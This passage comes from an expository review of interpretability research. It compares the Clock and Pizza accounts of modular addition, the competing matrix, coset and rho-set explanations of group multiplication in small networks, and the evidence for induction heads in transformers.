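The phase varies from neuron to neuron, but the two sums in brackets are the same for every neuron in the group. However many neurons there are, their values depend on only two numbers per input pair, so the table of values has rank 2. The two numbers are the coordinates of the vector sum of the input points, which is twice the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm. When plotted for all input pairs, these points fill a disc.

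If the phases differ, the neurons depend on four separate numbers, cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), and the table has rank 4. These numbers give a position on each of two circles, and that pair of positions is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Adding matching coordinates flattens a torus into a disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a simpler member of the same family. However, the flattening loses information. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different torus coordinates, (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87), but both land at the centre of the disc. A network that starts from a torus therefore does not have the Pizza's problem with opposite pairs.

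The point that the Clock computes, (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))), appears in neither case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The theorem assumes simple neurons, which excludes products from the start, so this conclusion also depends on whether real networks have such neurons.

### Phases in 2,812 networks

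To find out, the team trained networks of four designs, all with one hidden layer and *p* = 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention and either added the embeddings or placed them side by side. According to two appendices, there were 703 networks of each design, or 2,812 in total, though the main text can be read as describing only 703 altogether.

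The researchers recorded which input pair produced the strongest response in each neuron they drew from these networks. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks at a pair with *a* = *b*. The peaks lay on this diagonal in the networks that add the embeddings, clustered around it in both kinds of transformer, and were widely scattered in the side-by-side networks. As a second estimate, the researchers used the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

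They then measured how far apart the designs were with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. Between the two types of attention, the main text gives 0.0237 for peaks and 0.0181 for centres. An appendix gives slightly larger values for the same comparison, along with the values for the other designs:

| Designs compared | Peaks | Centres |
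|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary attention and side by side | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and side by side | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Added embeddings and side by side | 0.289 | 0.261 |

Every difference is statistically significant, including the one between the two types of attention, but even a slight difference would be with 20,000 points sampled from each distribution. The sizes of the differences are more informative. The two transformers resemble each other more than either resembles a network without attention.

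For deeper networks, the team used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. They are 1, 0, 0 for a disc; 1, 1, 0 for a circle; and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. In networks with one, two and three layers, 100 of each kind, the first layer usually had the Betti numbers of a disc for both types of attention and for added embeddings, and those of a torus for the side-by-side design. Later layers moved towards a circle, as the answer requires. This agrees with the phase results but is weaker evidence, because any solid shape without holes has the same Betti numbers as a disc.

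The most direct evidence comes from the two networks that Zhong and colleagues used as their examples of a Pizza and a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded both and examined one frequency in each, 17 in the Pizza and 21 in the Clock. In both, two principal components accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the first-layer neurons, and the points formed a disc. The version of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' paper presented in 2026 adds a similarity score from 0 to 1. The first layer of ordinary-attention networks scores 0.974 against the disc and 0.012 against the Clock's circle, while the first layer of constant-attention networks scores 0.988 and about 0.

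### What the measurements could miss

These results make it hard to argue that attention does all the multiplying in an ordinary transformer. If it did, a first-layer neuron would respond equally to every pair with the same sum, and nothing would make its peak lie near the diagonal. It is harder to rule out that attention does some of the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, and they found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks add a wave in *a* + *b* to the simple pattern. These neurons can still peak on the diagonal, so the phase distributions would not reveal the added wave.

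That small contribution may matter most for nearly opposite inputs. They fall close to the centre of the disc, where the simple part of the signal almost vanishes, so a weak wave in *a* + *b* could determine the answer. These pairs barely affect a figure like 99 percent of variation. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding, the constant-attention network's accuracy depended on the difference between the inputs, but the ordinary network's did not. If the ordinary network's first layer had received only a disc, it should have failed on nearly opposite pairs too. The replacement test by McCracken and colleagues suggests otherwise, because transformers kept their accuracy with purely simple neurons in the first layer. But those networks had all their frequencies, so some could compensate where others failed. A better test would be to remove the wave in *a* + *b* from the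 published Clock network while keeping a single circle.

The theorem also separates the disc from the torus more sharply than the data do. It gives a disc only when the phases are exactly equal, and any mismatch gives a torus. The transformers' phases are close but unequal, so their discs are approximations. Even constant attention does not produce an exact sum, probably because the residual stream at the last position still carries a separate copy of the second number's embedding.

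The older metrics also separate the two types of attention better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of inputs and answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. They argue that this metric and distance irrelevance only detect whether a neuron's phases are equal. Networks that add embeddings and networks that place them side by side lay near opposite extremes, and the transformers fell between them and overlapped. In the appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics". But in their table the two are 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity, which is labeled a very strong difference, and only 0.208 apart on distance irrelevance. They also describe the transformers in the appendix as "far from vector addition", which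 is hard to reconcile with the main text, where the transformers are nearly the same as networks that add their embeddings.

The new survey also did not repeat the original training conditions. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the pairs, all at once, with a weight decay of 2. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90 percent, in batches of 59, with a different form of weight penalty set to 0.000025 for ordinary attention and 0.000001 for constant attention. The learning rate also differed between the two attention designs, so attention may not be the only cause of the differences between them. The survey shows what is typical under its own settings, and the team's only evidence about the earlier settings is the pair of downloaded networks.

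Networks without circular embeddings are still only partly explained. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues neither filter them out nor report on them separately. McCracken and colleagues attribute them all to principal components that belong to different frequencies, as in one network with four groups of neurons at frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. This accounts for the Lissajous figures, but it does not fully explain why so many networks failed the circularity test. The test matches each component to its own best frequency, so a network whose components were pure waves of different frequencies would pass.

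### Disagreements about facts and about description

The evidence favours the view that the first MLP layer mostly receives a sum of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza. The remaining factual dispute is whether attention's small contribution is necessary. If it is not, networks with constant and ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, even when the comparison includes every intermediate quantity.

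Whether a torus network runs that algorithm too depends on the level of description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all four designs as versions of one map from the torus to the circle, which the Clock's identities describe. But any network that starts with two numbers on a circle and ends with the point for their sum carries out this map, whatever its intermediate steps. Networks therefore agree at this level almost entirely because they get the answers right. McCracken and colleagues face a similar problem when they place their abstract algorithm at the neuroscientist David Marr's "computational level", which specifies what problem a system solves. Marr used a separate algorithmic level to specify how the system solves it.

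As described, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms if we judge them by their intermediate quantities. The torus is a third starting point, with four quantities where the disc has two. But newer evidence mostly suggests that the networks once labelled Clock and Pizza do not contain different algorithms.

Papers from 2026 differ on whether to call the Clock and the Pizza two algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites them as proof that several algorithmic solutions exist, and mentions the unifying account in the same review. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) starts from the torus-to-circle map and correctly predicts that efficient attacks on these networks target the frequencies they use. That result supports the general picture of waves, but it doesn't show whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, because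 both would be vulnerable to such attacks.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* still treats the Pizza as a distinct alternative and rules it out for its own networks. In its tests, the Clock's waves explain 81 percent of the variance even in artificial logits built from the Pizza formula, so the two are easy to confuse. Adding the Pizza's terms to the fit raised the explained share by 0.19 for those logits, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks. These networks may still not be Clocks, because they receive their two inputs side by side, the design for which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus.

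## Do networks that learn group multiplication share one method?

Modular addition is one case of a much broader task, group multiplication. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (*ab*)*c* equals *a*(*bc*). One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, and groups of this kind are called cyclic. In other groups, combining elements does not work like moving around a circle. Three teams have analysed small networks trained to multiply in these non-cyclic groups, and each described the method differently.

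### Permutations and cosets

The dispute centres on groups of permutations, which can be pictured as ways of moving cards between numbered places. With three places there are six permutations, and they form the group S₃. One leaves every card in place, three swap two cards, and two move every card along by one place. The order of the moves matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. The product *ab* means applying *b* first and then *a*. The group S₅ of permutations of five cards has 120 elements, so its multiplication table has 14,400 entries.

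A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In S₃, the identity and the two permutations that move every card form a subgroup. These three are the even permutations, which take an even number of swaps. The two permutations that leave the card in place 3 where it is form another subgroup.

Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. A left coset of the second subgroup, where the fixed element is applied last, contains all permutations that send the card in place 3 to one particular place. A right coset, where the fixed element is applied first, contains all permutations that bring the card from one particular place into place 3. Each kind of coset divides the whole group into parts of equal size, just as remainders divide the whole numbers.

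### Groups as matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. A representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones, and S₃ has three irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns 1 to everything, which is useless for calculation. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The third comes from putting the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the plane, and can be described by a 2 × 2 matrix.

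The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the character of an element is the trace of its matrix. In the triangle representation, the identity has character 2, the three swaps have 0, and the other two permutations have −1. Each character is the number of cards the permutation leaves in place, minus one. No element ever has a higher character than the identity.

S₅ has seven irreducible representations: the trivial and sign representations, two with 4 × 4 matrices, two with 5 × 5 matrices and one with 6 × 6 matrices. The standard representation, which has 4 × 4 matrices, rearranges the five corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. Its character is again the number of cards left in place, minus one. Multiplying the standard representation by the sign gives the other representation with 4 × 4 matrices, called standard-sign.

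### Multiplication by matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks multiply group elements in three steps, where ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a* in some irreducible representation:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply ρ(*ab*) by the matrix for the inverse of *c*. The trace of the result is the logit for *c*.

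If *c* is the right answer, the last product is the matrix of the identity, which has the highest possible trace. In the triangle representation of S₃, the right answer gets a trace of 2, the two other permutations of the same parity get −1, and the three of opposite parity get 0. A network can add the traces from several representations. Adding the sign representation gives 3 for the right answer, 0 for the others of the same parity and −1 for the rest. This increases the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 2 to 3.

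The Clock algorithm is a special case. For a cyclic group, the matrix for *a* rotates the plane by the angle *wa*. Its first row is cos(*wa*), −sin(*wa*), and its second row is sin(*wa*), cos(*wa*). Multiplying two such matrices adds their angles, and writing out the entries of the product gives the two trigonometric identities that the Clock uses. The trace in step 3 is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the Clock's logit. Each frequency is a separate irreducible representation, so Clock networks that use different frequencies use different representations.

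To test the proposal, Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on 40 percent of the multiplication table of S₅. The network had no attention, separate embeddings for the two inputs and a single layer of 128 neurons. The characters of just two representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70 percent. Of the neurons, 119 handled only the standard representation, seven handled only the sign representation and two never fired. Removing the part of the activations that matched the standard ρ(*ab*) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

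Step 2 has the weakest support, and later work questioned the same step in the Clock. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication in full only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers, 1 or −1. For two such numbers *s* and *t*, |*s* + *t*| − |*s* − *t*| = 2*st*, and four ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values. For the standard representation, ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11.3 percent of the neurons' variance, while ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) together accounted for 76.7 percent. The researchers could extract the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the activations almost without error, but this, like a successful probe, shows only that the information is present, not how ReLU produced it.

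### Seven groups and fifty seeds

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on seven groups: two cyclic groups, with 113 and 118 elements; the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides; S₅ and S₆; and A₅, the even permutations in S₅. They trained 56 networks, an MLP and a transformer for each group with each of four seeds. In all 56, a few representations accounted for nearly all of the embeddings, and ρ(*ab*) appeared in the neurons. The researchers concluded that every network uses the three-step algorithm.

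The logits for the non-cyclic groups fit that conclusion less well. The characters explained 25 to 85 percent of their variance, compared with 93 to 99 percent for the cyclic groups. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ReLU, which can only approximate a matrix product. A shortfall would also appear if the networks computed something related to the characters but not identical to them.

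The choice of representations varied a great deal. The four transformers trained on addition modulo 113 learned these frequencies:

| Seed | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only the frequency 56 occurs twice. The MLPs trained on the same task used between 10 and 15 frequencies each, although they had fewer parameters. With A₅, two transformers relied on the two representations with 3 × 3 matrices, and another used only the standard representation, so it shared no representation with the other two.

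Cyclic groups have many similar representations, so variation among networks is less surprising there than in S₅, which has only six besides the trivial one. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 more MLPs on S₅. Most networks learned exactly two representations, typically sign and standard, which were the most common overall. Networks learned standard-sign and the two representations with 5 × 5 matrices less often, at roughly equal rates, and never learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. As the researchers had expected, networks tended to learn representations with small matrices, but they often learned a 5 × 5 representation when a 4 × 4 one would have been enough. They consistently learned the sign representation first, even though it cannot solve the task by itself.

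Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. All the networks used circuits from one family, which has one possible circuit per representation. But networks with the same architecture and data learned different circuits from that family, in different numbers and sometimes in a different order. Someone who studied only their first S₅ network would have found two of the six possible circuits.

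### Multiplication by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. Each neuron adds two numbers, one from each input, before applying ReLU. In one neuron, these numbers took only a few distinct values across the 120 permutations of S₅, and each value corresponded to one coset of a subgroup.

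Consider a neuron that helps to decide whether the product *ab* moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The permutation *b* acts first and sends that card to some place *k*. The card reaches place 1 only if *a* then moves the card in place *k* to place 1. The neuron uses these values:

| Place *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from *a*, if it moves the card in place *k* to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
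| Value from *b*, if it moves the card in place 5 to place *k* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose *b* sends the card to place 2, which contributes −2. If *a* moves the card in place 2 to place 1, it contributes 2, and the sum is zero. If *a* instead moves the card in place 4 there, it contributes −2, and the sum is −4. The sum is zero exactly when both permutations involve the same place *k*, which means that the product moves the card from 5 to 1.

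ReLU also turns negative sums such as −4 into zero, so the neuron misses half of the mismatches. Of the 25 combinations, five are matches, ten give a positive sum and ten a negative one, so the neuron outputs zero in 15 cases, only five of which are matches. A second neuron with all signs reversed fires in the ten cases that the first one misses. Their outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only for a match. When either neuron fires, it counts as evidence against every answer that moves the card from place 5 to place 1. There is one such test for each of the 25 pairs of places, and together the results identify the permutation completely.

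Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For every neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 subgroups of S₆ for the one whose cosets best described the neuron's values. They scored each fit by dividing the sum of the variances within the cosets by the total variance, so a score of 0 means that the neuron is constant on every coset. The best score was below 1 for over 99.2 percent of neurons and below one millionth for the vast majority. Removing the neurons with scores of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and lowered it to 99 and 98 percent in the other two.

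The subgroups also varied between seeds, so strong universality fails under this description too. Every network had some neurons for the subgroups that keep one card in place, but many also had neurons for other subgroups.

### Which evidence separates the accounts

Both teams studied the same kind of network, and much of their evidence fits either account.

| Finding | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
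|---|---|---|
| Logits correlate with characters | Explains it | Explains it |
| Removing the identified parts ruins performance | Explains it | Explains it |
| Each neuron uses a single representation | Explains it | Explains it in part |
| Each neuron is constant on cosets | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar effects on the logits | Does not explain it | Explains it |

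The first row is weaker support for matrices than it looks. In the standard representation, the logit that Chughtai and colleagues predict for *c* is a character equal to the number of cards that *c* and *ab* send to the same place, minus one. Counting the cosets that *c* and *ab* share gives the same number without the minus one. Subtracting one from every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so we could not tell the two methods apart from a perfect network's logits. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link between the methods.

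The last row compares how pairs of neurons affect the logits. The average correlation was 0.814 for neurons that respond to the same coset and −0.002 for neurons that share only a type of subgroup. Neurons in the second group often use the same representation, so one would expect their effects to be correlated too if a representation were the basic unit of the computation.

The third row is a problem for the coset account. A function that is constant on cosets usually contains several representations, but the neurons contained only one. Stander and colleagues observed that the coset values were arranged so that all the others cancelled, but did not know why. Contrary to Chughtai and colleagues, they also found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, and they could not reproduce the lookup table of matrices that team had reported.

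Stander and colleagues particularly emphasize their interventions. Reversing the sign of one input's values cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs did no harm, as expected if the two values have to cancel. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should make each neuron a perfect detector of mismatches. Mean loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, even though the network had never been trained with that function.

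In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed that these results are much weaker evidence than they seem. They repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. These networks cannot use exact cosets because 53 is prime, yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction as before. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value again lowered the loss, from 0.0711 to 0.0045.

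The reason is that ReLU(*x*) = (*x* + |*x*|)/2. In these networks the *x*/2 parts cancel when the neurons are added up, leaving only |*x*|/2, so switching to |*x*| doubles the logits. For a network that is almost always right, doubling the logits roughly squares the loss. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so doubling accounts for most of the drop that Stander and colleagues saw.

### Corners that change places

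Wu and colleagues found a structure, which they call a ρ-set, that explains both the single representations and the cosets. A ρ-set is a finite set of points that the matrices of a representation permute. In the triangle representation of S₃, the three corners form a ρ-set, and in the standard representation of S₅, the five corners do.

We can describe how a network uses the five corners by choosing a fixed direction and calling each corner's position along it its height. The corners are centred on zero, so their heights add up to zero, as in 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. The neuron for places 1 and 5 takes the height of the place from which *a* brings a card to place 1, and subtracts the height of the place to which *b* sends the card in place 5. With these heights, it is exactly the coset neuron described above.

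The complete circuit has 25 neurons, one for each pair of places, and all of them use the same heights. The neuron for places *i* and *j* lowers the logit of every candidate that moves the card in place *j* to place *i*, compared with the other candidates. Now take any candidate *c* and look at the five neurons that count against it:

1. If *c* is the right answer, the two heights cancel in all five neurons, and *c* receives no penalty.
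2. If *c* is wrong, at least one of the five differences is not zero, provided that all the heights are different.
3. The five differences still add up to zero, because each height is added once and subtracted once. At least one of them must therefore be positive.
4. ReLU lets the positive difference through, and the logit of *c* falls below that of the right answer.

No neuron in this circuit has to compute a matrix product, and the circuit works with ReLU as it is. Its logits resemble characters, but a character counts all misplaced cards equally, while this circuit gives more weight to a mistake between places with very different heights. This may partly explain why characters left so much of the variance unexplained outside the cyclic groups.

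Both earlier observations follow from this structure. Each neuron uses one representation because its inputs are projections of that representation's matrices. It is constant on cosets because a permutation sends each corner to a corner, so there are only five possible heights. Wu and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if a neuron's weights for one input use a single representation and are constant on cosets, they must come from a ρ-set. Neither property is enough by itself. The character of the standard representation uses one representation but is not constant on cosets, and a function that is 1 on a subgroup and 0 elsewhere always contains the trivial representation and at least one other.

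The size of the ρ-set also helps to explain why networks in the 50-seed experiment learned standard much more often than standard-sign, although both have 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for standard has five points and requires 25 neurons, while the smallest for standard-sign has ten points and requires 100. The representation that no network learned needs the most of any, at least 20 points and 400 neurons, and the networks had only 128 neurons.

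### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy without running the network on every input. The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In the idealised ρ-set network, the right answer wins by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the program has to check only one pair. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised network's. For any pair where this limit is smaller than the margin, the real network must answer correctly.

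They applied the test to 100 networks trained on S₅. For 45 percent of them, the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all inputs. For roughly half, the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero even though the networks were accurate.

Many of these failures had an identifiable cause. In some networks the neurons did not share one direction, so the heights differed between neurons, and these networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, some of the required pairs of corners had no neuron. At least one of these problems affected 45 percent of the S₅ networks, 48 percent of the S₄ networks and 78 percent of the A₅ networks. How these networks reach the right answers is still unclear.

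The same kind of proof, when based on cosets, gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation of the coset account, because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything an explanation leaves open. The coset account allows many choices of values that cancel for the right combinations, including some that would make a poor network because they nearly cancel for wrong combinations too. It also does not specify how strongly each neuron should affect each logit.

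### What later work has settled

The three accounts differ partly in their level of description. The same neuron can both have coset values and project a representation, and in the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the two properties always occurred together. However, the claim that the neurons multiply matrices concerns an intermediate step that the ρ-set circuit does not perform. Chughtai and colleagues correctly identified the components but not how the network combines them. Their ablations could not reveal the error, because removing a representation disables the circuit under any of the three accounts. Their finding that different seeds lead to different representations does not depend on the disputed step, so it still holds.

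A theoretical result by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) supports part of the unified account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, they studied two-layer networks trained on a complete multiplication table. Using an approximation that holds while the logits are small, they proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different), and which one depends largely on the random starting weights. They also proved that the neuron's coefficients take the simplest possible matrix form, called rank one, which Wu and colleagues had observed in trained networks.

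The theorem leaves open whether the networks use cosets or matrix multiplication. Rank-one weights are constant on cosets only if they also involve special points such as the corners, and the proof does not require this. The networks in the proof also square their inputs, where the earlier ones used ReLU. Since (*s* + *t*)² contains the term 2*st*, a squaring neuron can multiply directly, so these networks might combine their inputs differently from the earlier ones. He and colleagues prove that the resulting network answers correctly only for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, and they rely on experiments for the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists which representations a network will learn as an open problem. Neither work explains the S₅ networks for which the ρ-set proof failed.

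## Do induction heads appear in every transformer language model?

The networks compared so far each learned one task, small enough for researchers to check every input. A language model learns many tasks at once from ordinary text, so a comparison has to start with a mechanism that researchers can recognise in models of very different sizes. The best-known one is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers have found heads that behave this way in transformers with two to 40 layers, but the heads can be implemented in more than one way, and they matter more in some models than in others.

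### The two-step mechanism

After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" (counting each word and the full stop as one token), a sensible guess for the next token is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. In general, the sequence is A B ... A and the prediction is B.

To make this prediction, a model needs two attention heads in different layers. To get its relevance scores, a head computes a vector called a query for the current token and another called a key for each position it can attend to, multiplies the two number by number and adds up the results. The information it copies from a position is called the value. In the example, "sat" is at position 3 and the second "cat" is at position 9:

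1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 3, it adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes the key at position 3 from this record, and the query at position 9 from the current token, "cat". The two match, so the head attends from position 9 to position 3.
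3. The head copies the value at position 3, which raises the logit for "sat".

Two heads compose when the later one uses the earlier one's output. Here that output goes into the later head's key, which researchers call K-composition. In Q-composition it goes into the query, and in V-composition into the value. A normal one-layer transformer cannot have induction heads, because its relevance scores depend only on the two tokens being compared, and the token "sat" by itself contains no information about "cat".

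### Scoring the heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues carried out the first large survey of induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Some of them had already worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. Reading the weights of larger models is much harder, so the team defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Using random tokens rules out heads that only predict which words tend to go together.

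The definition has two parts, prefix matching and copying. To measure prefix matching, the researchers repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and calculated the average share of attention that the head gave to the tokens an induction head should attend to. For example, at the seventh token of the second copy, an ideal head attends to the eighth token of the first copy. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sequence, and ranges from −1 to 1.

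In small models without MLPs, the team could check the prefix-matching score against the weights. Multiplying the relevant matrices of a previous-token head and a later head gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how strongly a given current token makes the later head attend to positions that come right after another given token. Induction requires high values on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, correlated well with the score.

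### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models. Most were small transformers with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. Six were larger, ranging from 13 million to 13 billion weights. The team saved each small model 200 times during training and each larger one 14 or 15 times.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly within the first few billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed almost constant. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about one and a half times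 as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models had no induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

The models' mistakes changed in a way that fits this explanation. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, one model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

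This is strong evidence that induction heads recur across model sizes and designs. It is weaker evidence that they recur across random seeds, because the team trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

### Causal evidence in small models

Two things that appear at the same time may have a common cause. As Olsson and colleagues point out, models may learn at this moment to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one of several results. To test the connection, they altered the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

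*k*ⱼ′ = *sk*ⱼ + (1 − *s*)*k*ⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. The change gives each head direct access to the preceding token, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change went through the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The result fits the hypothesis well, although the change could also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token.

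Ablations gave more direct evidence. The team ran each small model once and saved all its attention patterns, then ran it again with the saved patterns in place and the output of one head set to zero. They did this more than 50,000 times, across models and at different points in training. In the small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The method would reveal much less about previous-token heads, because they mainly affect later attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

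Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer that depends on it only incidentally, and an MLP layer that normally uses two heads may still work with one. Removing most other heads also made in-context learning appear to improve by this measure, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction can improve more with context.

For the six larger models, the team had no ablations, because the computation would have been too expensive. They graded their own evidence as follows:

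| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later papers often cite the result without these distinctions. For example, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the original study traced most of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads, but the study showed this only for small models without MLPs.

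### Different circuits with the same attention pattern

Other researchers soon found the same behaviour in other models. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported probable induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available models. When a passage appeared twice, almost every token in the second copy attended, in these heads, to the token that followed its match in the first copy.

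A high score does not show how a head arrives at this pattern, however. Olsson and colleagues themselves saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream. In the example about the cat, it would work like this:

1. At position 9, an earlier head attends to the previous "cat", at position 2, and copies its position.
2. The induction head turns "position 2" into "position 3" and uses the result as its query.
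3. The head attends to position 3 and copies "sat".

This mechanism uses Q-composition where the usual one uses K-composition. It also computes a different intermediate quantity. The usual circuit stores "the token before this one was 'cat'" at position 3, while this one stores "the last 'cat' was at position 2" at position 9. If an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate quantities, these are two algorithms, even though they produce the same final attention pattern and prediction. Models that do not add positions to the residual stream, including those in the survey, cannot use the Q-composition mechanism.

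Interchange interventions could distinguish the two mechanisms. If we replaced the record of the preceding token at position 3 with one from a text where that token was "dog", the usual induction head would no longer attend to position 3, but the head in GPT-2 would be unaffected. If we instead changed the stored position at 9 from 2 to 5, the GPT-2 head should attend to position 6 and predict "mat". The trace should also distinguish the mechanisms, because it counts only K-composition with previous-token heads, but the prefix-matching score can't, since both heads attend to the right place.

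Many later studies rely on attention scores alone to identify induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that its induction heads are "behavioural" and that identifying a true one would require checking the mechanism. Its experiments disabled the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. This is a reasonable way to test whether such heads matter, but not whether a model has any, because some heads would score highest even in a model with no induction heads.

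Heads with high prefix-matching scores can also differ in what they do with the tokens they attend to. In the largest model that Olsson and colleagues examined, one head copied text literally and had a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German, had a higher prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. The team suspects that later layers process this head's output further. They could not work out the full mechanism of such heads, so it remains a conjecture that these heads run the two-step algorithm on more abstract features instead of exact tokens.

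Even where the standard circuit is present, its two heads may not fully account for induction. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replicated the finding in two-layer models without MLPs, then replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches recovered about 65 percent. Allowing matches of two consecutive tokens added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter unexplained.

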